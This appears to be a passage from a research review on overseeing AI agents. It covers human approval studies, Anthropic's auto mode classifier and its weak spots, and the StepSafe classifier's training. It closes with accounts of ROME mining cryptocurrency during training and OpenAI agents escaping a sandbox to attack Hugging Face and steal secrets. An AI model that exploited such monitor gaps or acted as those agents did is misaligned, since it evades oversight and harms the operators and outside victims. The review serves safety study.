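If either the tester or the classifier could veto a command, they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder than average for people too.

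Neither the testers nor the classifier would adequately guard against catastrophic actions. Even the classifier missed about one dangerous command in nine, roughly the failure rate engineers assume for a plant operator responding to an alarm.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed the same. Some of the drop may be due to differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The early figure is more worrying, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of those misses. People in Mackworth's vigilance experiments did far better than the testers, even after two hours.

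Developers might be more careful with their own code, where a mistake would harm them. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It reported no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. These limits are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work.

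People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, or about 68% if we exclude a low-risk call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them allowed. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

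Two differences from Anthropic's study probably helped. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones participants should refuse, so they had no time to get used to approving everything.

Reducing the number of prompts did not improve people's judgement. In a second group, a language model approved 8 harmless actions and left 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of those 7. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. After statistical adjustment, this group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who were asked to approve every action.

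### How the classifier decides

The Blocker was trained on an overseer's decisions, but auto mode uses a general language model with written instructions. This is an advantage here, because a classifier trained to imitate Anthropic's testers would learn to approve most of the dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop in agents, in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

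Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, describes the steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode ignores standing rules known to be broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
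3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. In a fast first stage, it answers only yes or no to blocking the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The instructions include more than 20 rules against actions such as permanently destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

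The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The agent's explanations therefore cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file cannot reach it directly. But the classifier may also lack facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job or made up its name.

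When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. If the program is running without a user interface, it shuts down instead.

Anthropic measured both stages on real tool calls by its employees, on real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

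| | False-alarm rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions as the first stage alone. Uber made a similar tradeoff with its braking pause, but had an operator in the car. A developer may leave auto mode running for hours with nobody watching.

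Retrying after a block can also raise the risk. If an agent made three different attempts at a dangerous action, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts alike and the agent has instructions not to work around a block.

### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

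The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about 9. The true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Each of the 52 came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for this one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

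Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness directly and reported an 81% miss rate. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The user's aim was clear, but the requests were often vague about which items the agent could touch. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the agent must leave alone a job with almost the same name. Any action that affected an item outside the request counted as unsafe.

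The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe:

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| Actions that the classifier judged | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Part of the difference from 17% arises because the classifier does not review every action. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. In the test, the edit had the same effect as the deletion. In practice, an edit would have that effect only where a project file controls a live system, as some configuration files do. Version control could then restore the file, but not necessarily whatever the live system had deleted.

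Even among the unsafe actions that it judged, the classifier missed 70.3%, probably mainly because the scenarios placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling them apart often required knowing who owned a job or file, and the classifier could not see the tool results that contained this information. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request covered a wide range. The mix of tasks explains some of that difference, but a command that deletes one wrong item can also look more routine than one that deletes many.

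Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's, because they designed a stress test rather than a sample of ordinary work. Another language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The result is still useful because users often make vague requests in ordinary work and may not realise how much the agent has to guess. With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% without permission checks, a difference of only about four tasks.

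The test also used the April 2026 version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. But *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October comparison of approval systems, notes that file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier.

Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same requests, so their study cannot show whether a person would have done better. Someone who knew the project might recognise a colleague's job by its name, but a person who saw only the command would have the same problem as the classifier.

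### Results after the classifier was strengthened

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack it with artificial examples. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across the seen and unseen attacks together fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

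Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

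This comparison comes from real work, but it does not show that auto mode reduced harm by more than half. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands manually may have been working on riskier systems. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 24 with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite equal harm in the two modes.

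Another result was that none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions succeeded. Willison (2026), a software blogger, wanted more independent confirmation of this. The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the same company's latest models with no permission checks.

By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

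That advice seems at odds with a study in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes sense if someone who knows the system carefully reviews a few important changes instead of clicking through hundreds of prompts. But the testers caught only 17% early in a session, so a shorter list of prompts is probably not enough to make people review carefully.

### Do better displays help people catch errors?

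Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user understands and arrives at a natural point to stop and think. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so these rates do not show that people are 13 times better at spotting danger in plans. A sensible plan can also lead to a dangerous command.

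In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether better displays help people find mistakes in an agent's work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that searches the web and can run code. In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket, and only three participants noticed.

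The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. Several participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and people approving plans could make the same mistake.

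The researchers then built a new display around the checklist, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. In the third study, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, only two more correct judgements out of 48.

That small gain came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer also became more confident in it, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a 7-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside requirements the agent reported as met may have contributed. A requirement could have a tick even if the agent had not met it.

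These participants reviewed finished answers, not commands awaiting approval, and their number was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The study still shows that a display can save time and increase confidence without lowering the miss rate.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked more closely at where checking fails. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

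Most participants did try to check the code. The researchers counted how many of the 71 cases reached each stage:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| The extra checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it this way | 26 |

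Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss came between the first two stages, when people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, but rerunning the supplied example would not. A prompt that only tells people to check carefully may therefore lead them to do more checking without finding more defects.

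Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Feedback may have taught them what to look for, but practice could also explain some of the gain.

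A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, auto mode hands control to a person at a good moment, because several blocks in a row are a visible sign of trouble. Anthropic does not report in either of its two accounts how often people then make the right decision.

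## StepSafe: a classifier trained to stop an agent before harm is irreversible

Anthropic's auto mode decides whether a coding agent's next command may run. But harm often builds up over several steps, and a classifier that blocks at the first faint sign of trouble will stop a lot of legitimate work. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a classifier to choose when to intervene.

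StepSafe comes in two sizes, built on open language models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Before each of the agent's actions, StepSafe receives the task, the access rules, the earlier steps and the proposed action. It writes a short explanation, then allows the action, pauses the task to ask a question, or stops the action. It also gives a risk score from 0 to 100. The agent waits for the verdict, so the classifier can still prevent the harm at the last step.

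### Three landmarks and a reward for each stage

For each unsafe run in the training data, a language model marked three steps:

- the signal, *s*, the first step at which the danger is visible
- the boundary, *b*, the step that breaks a rule
- the last preventable step, *h*, the latest step at which intervening still prevents the harm

They come in the order *s* ≤ *b* ≤ *h*, and two or all three can fall on the same step. The intervention window runs from *s* to *h*, so the classifier has *h* − *s* + 1 chances to intervene.

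During training, the software replays a recorded run. If the classifier continues, it sees the next recorded action, and if it asks or stops, the replay ends. Each decision earns a reward that depends on the stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
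| At the boundary, if the harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a clinic's agent has to send an outside auditor the number of appointments in a month. The clinic's rules forbid copying patient records out of the records system.

| Step | Proposed action | Landmark | Best decision |
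|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the auditor's request | | Continue (+1) |
| 2 | Count the appointments | | Continue (+1) |
| 3 | Open the export page for full patient records | Signal | Ask (+1) |
| 4 | Copy the records into a spreadsheet | Boundary | Stop (+1) |
| 5 | Attach the spreadsheet to a draft email | | Stop (+1) |
| 6 | Send the email | Last preventable step | Stop (+1) |

At step 3 there may be a good reason for opening the page, so a question is better than a stop. Copying the records at step 4 breaks the rule, but the clinic can still delete the spreadsheet. Nobody can take back the email once it is sent. A question at step 6 would also delay the email, but it earns −1, the same as letting the email go. That score makes sense if the person who answers is likely to approve without reading.

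Changing the rewards makes the classifier more or less cautious. Gu and colleagues raised one reward, for correctly continuing before the signal, from 1 to 1.25. The smaller StepSafe then left 84.3% of safe runs alone, up from 80.0%, but the share of unsafe runs it missed or caught too late rose from 27.6% to 32.4%.

### Giving credit to each decision

A common way to train such a model is to replay the same run several times, give each replay one overall score, and reinforce every decision in the replays that scored above average. But a single score doesn't separate a replay's correct decisions from its mistakes. Suppose the model asks at step 3 in one replay of the clinic's task and never intervenes in another. The second replay gets a bad score, so training discourages its correct decisions to continue at steps 1 and 2 along with the later mistakes.

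StepSafe's training instead compares decisions made at the same step, with the same history. Suppose eight replays reach step 3, where five ask (+1) and three continue (−1). The credit for each decision is its own reward minus the average reward of the other seven:

credit for asking = 1 − (4 − 3)/7 ≈ 0.86

credit for continuing = −1 − (5 − 2)/7 ≈ −1.43

At steps 1 and 2, all eight continue and earn the same reward, so the credit for those steps is zero regardless of any mistake at step 6. Safe steps greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so the training also gives the two groups equal total weight.

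On its own, this change had a modest effect. In a comparison of training methods on the 4-billion-parameter model, it reduced the share of unsafe runs missed or caught too late from 31.5% to 26.4%, but it also reduced the share of safe runs left alone from 73.4% to 70.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from intervening more often.

The classifier also learns nothing from the comparison when all eight replays make the same mistake. Before this stage of training, all eight sampled decisions were wrong at 5% of the steps the researchers checked. They added a second method, self-distillation, in which a copy of the model acts as its teacher. This copy sees the correct decision and the reasons for it, and training reinforces the words in the classifier's response that this information makes more likely.

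### Rules drawn from false alarms

The annotations for a dangerous step can show the teacher which rule the agent is about to break and what harm would follow, but a safe step has no violation to explain. When the researchers gave the teacher only explanations of violations, the share of safe runs left alone fell from 79.1% to 77.1%.

They therefore used the classifier's false alarms. The software logs each one and groups them by the type of violation reported and the type of action flagged. Once a group contains at least three false alarms from at least two runs, the model writes a rule explaining when such an action is harmless. For example, if StepSafe kept flagging a clinic for sending records to the hospital treating a patient, the rule might allow sending records when the access policy names the recipient.

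A bad rule could teach the classifier to ignore real violations. The software therefore tests each rule on up to three of the false alarms and up to five known violations of the same kind, including the most similar one it can find. It keeps the rule only if the rule excuses at least half of the false alarms and none of the violations. With only five violations, a rule that wrongly excused 20% of such cases would have about a one-in-three chance of passing if the five were a random sample, though including the most similar case makes the test harder to pass.

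With these rules, the share of safe runs left alone rose to 80.0%, while the share of unsafe runs missed in a timing test rose from 20.4% to 21.3%. The teacher uses the rules only during training, so StepSafe does not use them when it classifies a new action.

### Results on 4,033 recorded runs

Gu and colleagues tested StepSafe and other classifiers on 4,033 recorded runs from five safety benchmarks. An unsafe run counted as caught if the classifier intervened at or before the last preventable step. A question counted as an intervention only if the risk score was at least 50.

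| Classifier | Unsafe runs missed or caught too late | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe-4B | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, StepSafe-4B's starting point | 33.3% | 64.1% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

Training clearly improved the small model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model not specially trained for this task, beat both versions of StepSafe on both measures when given the same instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 beat the smaller version on both. StepSafe's main advantage is that it is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

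None of these classifiers is reliable enough to guard against catastrophic actions. If errors were independent, StepSafe-4B would have about a 4% chance of catching ten unsafe runs in a row, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 14%.

ShieldAgent misses the fewest unsafe runs because it flags most runs. Suppose 50 runs in 1,000 are dangerous. ShieldAgent would catch about 48 of them but interrupt about 620 of the 950 safe runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol would catch 41 and interrupt about 166. With ShieldAgent, someone would have to recheck two thirds of all runs, and fewer than one in ten of those would be dangerous. Even then, its chance of catching 100 dangerous runs in a row would be below 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ShieldAgent, because its designers built it to judge finished runs rather than single steps.

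The scoring also inflates the results of a classifier that raises many alarms, because a false alarm on a harmless early step counts as catching the harm that would have come later. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark, gave no credit for timing to alarms that came before the violation. A guard based on 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the runs in which a coding agent broke the rules, but also 78% of the clean ones. Only 23% of its detections fell between the first violation and three steps later, about the same as the 24% that picking steps at random would have achieved.

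Results also vary widely between benchmarks. In that test, GPT-4.1 mini, an older and cheaper model, caught 95% of the bad runs and flagged only 6% of the clean ones. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier, also called StepGuard, was 84.8% accurate on individual steps, while in StepSafe's tests it was 73.0% accurate on whole runs. A company could not use any of these rates to estimate how well a classifier would work on its own agents.

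The share of safe runs left alone also depends on their length. If safe runs had ten steps each and every step carried the same independent risk of a false alarm, leaving 80% of them alone would mean a false-alarm rate of about 2.2% per step. At that rate, only about a third of safe 50-step runs would finish without an interruption.

### How late is too late?

In the timing test, StepSafe-4B first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs and one step earlier in 29.4%. Gu and colleagues count both as timely. In another 19.5%, it first intervened two or more steps before the last preventable step, which they count as early because intervening then may stop harmless work.

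This standard does not quite match the one used in training. In the clinic example, asking at step 3 earns the highest possible reward, but the timing test would count it as three steps early. The conflict may seldom have mattered in the short benchmark runs, but it would matter more in a longer task. A classifier that waits until the last step at which harm can be prevented has no margin for error if it misjudges which action is irreversible.

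The landmarks are also uncertain, because one language model marked them and another checked them, with no human annotators. To test the landmarks, the researchers compared two catch rates for each of 14 classifiers, one that required the alarm to come in time and one that ignored timing. The two rates differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of the classifiers. This is good evidence that the model did not mark the harm too early, since many correct alarms would then have counted as late. But the comparison cannot detect harm marked too late, because if the model had always marked the final step of the run, every alarm would have been in time and the two rates would have been identical.

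Language models can be poor at finding the decisive step in a run. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents many times from different points in 47 failed runs to find the step where the chance of success dropped most. When four leading models read the same runs, only 7 of their 188 answers named that step. The decisive step in a programming task could be adopting a wrong idea, which is much harder to spot than an action such as sending an email. StepSafe's last preventable step is therefore probably more trustworthy than its signal.

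The definition also assumes that danger always becomes visible in time, because *s* can never come after *h*. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in 1,184 failed coding-agent runs checked by human annotators. Half of the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, but it took until about step 16 for half to show an outward sign of failure. A language model monitoring the runs step by step flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. Again, these were failed tasks rather than safety violations. If harm develops in the same way, the intervention window is empty, and training a classifier to time its response better will not help.

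The recordings also leave out how the agent would respond to being stopped. The replay ends when StepSafe stops an action, so the test cannot show whether the agent would have found a safe way to finish or another way to cause the same harm. The test also didn't include an agent learning against the classifier, so it cannot show whether such an agent would find harmful actions that StepSafe misses, as the Road Runner agent did with the Blocker.

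### Letting the run continue after an intervention

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured what happens after a supervising model steps in. Their agents, all small language models, did office work such as refunding customers for late deliveries at a simulated online shop. Five actions were irreversible: issuing a refund, cancelling an order, sending an email, adjusting the stock and declaring the task complete.

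Before each of these, the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with one of its own, after which the agent continued alone. It could not send the agent advice, and it did not know whether the run was heading for failure.

An agent might recover without help, so the researchers restored the simulation to the same point and tried both actions, five times each:

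effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeded four times after the replacement and once after its own action, the effect was +60 percentage points. Of the 87 runs, 62 nearly always failed when restarted and 25 nearly always succeeded.

| Supervisor | Intervened on failing runs | Effect on failing runs | Intervened on good runs | Effect on good runs |
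|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol both intervened on every failing run and on three good ones, so their detection scores are identical. Yet DeepSeek's interventions raised the success rate by 13 points more. A test that counted only alarms would have rated the two supervisors as equally good and nearly perfect, but even the best supervisor rescued fewer than half of the failing runs on average.

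GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have intervened too early. On average it stepped in less than a third of the way through a failing run, and 81% of its replacements made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then repeat its mistake later, when the supervisor had no intervention left. When the same model saw the whole run and knew that it had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. An overseer guarding against catastrophic actions would need to be able to block every one, since a single early correction may not prevent the harm.

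The supervisors' interventions did not lower the average success rate on good runs, but these runs were unusually robust. Canale and Soulis kept only runs in which the agent succeeded at least 80% of the time after a restart, which excluded the fragile runs that an interruption is most likely to cause to fail. Of the 25 runs they kept, 18 came from the strongest agent.

Interruptions hurt performance much more in another experiment. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a classifier to predict when an agent would fail. It ranked a failing example as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the form of intervention.

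They explain the result with a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it breaks:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention therefore helps only if *p* exceeds d / (r + d). In a pilot test on simulated household chores, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose by up to 2.8 points.

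This threshold treats a rescued task and a broken one as equally important. If each failure were a catastrophe as bad as 1,000 broken tasks, the same intervention would be worthwhile whenever more than about 0.5% of runs would otherwise fail. A high false-alarm rate can therefore be acceptable when the harm is severe enough, provided that intervention prevents it. If *r* is zero, intervention only breaks good runs, however accurate the classifier is.

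## Training and test runs in which people found out afterwards

In the cases described so far, a person or a classifier watched the agent as it acted. But companies that train today's agents run far more attempts at once than people can watch. In two recent incidents, people discovered only afterwards that agents had gone well beyond their tasks.

### Firewall alerts during Alibaba's training runs

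A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained ROME, a language-model agent, to write software and use other computer tools. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the agent mined cryptocurrency on the training servers and made unauthorised network connections during reinforcement learning. Its instructions did not mention these activities, and its tasks did not require them.

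Early one morning, the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. They assumed it was an ordinary security fault, such as a badly configured network or a break-in from outside, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team found the cause only when they compared the times of the alerts with the training logs and saw that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

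A person could have stopped the training after the first alert, which would have prevented the later violations but not the first. As at Milford Haven, people had an alarm but misidentified the cause. Stricter network rules could have blocked the traffic whether it came from an intruder or the agent, so the mistake need not have mattered much. The paper does not report whether the team tried stricter rules before they found the cause.

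It is also unclear when in training this happened. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section on preparing training data, some of which the team generated with other models.

The incident almost certainly took place in 2025, since the paper came out on 31 December of that year, but some press accounts date it wrongly. It attracted wide attention only in March 2026, after the head of another AI company quoted the passage on social media, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Axios then presented the paper as new in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed the case in its incident database under 7 March 2026 as *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network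 Tunneling*.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* gives the right publication date but wrongly states that the behaviour did not appear in training. The paper's point was that the first warning came from the firewall rather than the training statistics.

### Warnings before OpenAI's shutdown

The second incident happened in July 2026, during an evaluation. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

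OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that some of the behaviour began earlier, during training runs in May, when agents started communicating without permission. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert were not aware of the messaging |
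| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | It cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
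| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible | The next day, OpenAI asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool reported unusual activity at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly the next day |

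Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, the developer, did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals. Hugging Face ended the attack about two days after it began. The alert that led OpenAI to shut down the runs came more than eight days after the attack began, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own network.

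OpenAI's staff had two weeks to step in between the alert of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face, far longer than any driver or plant operator had in the earlier cases. They made an error of judgement, possibly because suspicious activity looked like part of an evaluation that asked agents to attack software. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July. It could have helped if it had led to a fuller investigation.

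On 5 July people intervened too narrowly. They fixed the weakness they had found and restarted the evaluations, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Saunders and colleagues had a similar problem with an early Road Runner Blocker, which stopped the agent's usual trick but not a new one.

The response on 19 July was also slow compared with how fast the agents acted. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines. The company has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect a serious problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the activity. If they had met both limits on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03, before the first theft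 of secrets that day in OpenAI's timeline, at 14:43.

### Reading everything, sampling and automatic alarms

Continuous human monitoring would have been difficult. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, or about nine a minute.

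Reading the records afterwards takes even longer. ROME's developers trained it on more than a million trajectories, each the record of one attempt at a task. Suppose a person spent just one minute on each of a million training runs:

1,000,000 × 1 minute ≈ 16,700 hours ≈ 8 working years

Reviewers would spend most of that time on harmless behaviour, as with the labels for the Atari Blocker. One minute is also very optimistic for a long run. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR's team examined contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were a million tokens long, one person would need about 32 working years to read all 1,300.

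There are two cheaper options. People can read a random sample, or they can investigate only the runs that trigger an automatic alarm. Suppose 100 runs in a million contain harmful behaviour, and that an alarm catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Human time | Harmful runs found |
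|---|---|---|
| Read every run for one minute | 16,700 hours | At most 100 |
| Read a random 1% for one minute each | 167 hours | About 1 |
| Investigate every alarm for ten minutes | 180 hours | At most 80 |

Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how common a problem is, but a poor way to catch every case. In this example, the sample would have about a 37% chance of containing no harmful run. Reviewers can improve the odds by choosing runs that look risky. For example, when ROME's developers checked the quality of their training data, experts read only a sample and paid particular attention to runs that automatic filters had marked as borderline or high-risk. But a harmful run that the filters don't mark may never reach a person.

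Another advantage of alarms is that they can go off while the agent is still running. But in both incidents people received alarms and at first misjudged them, so a higher catch rate would not have been enough.

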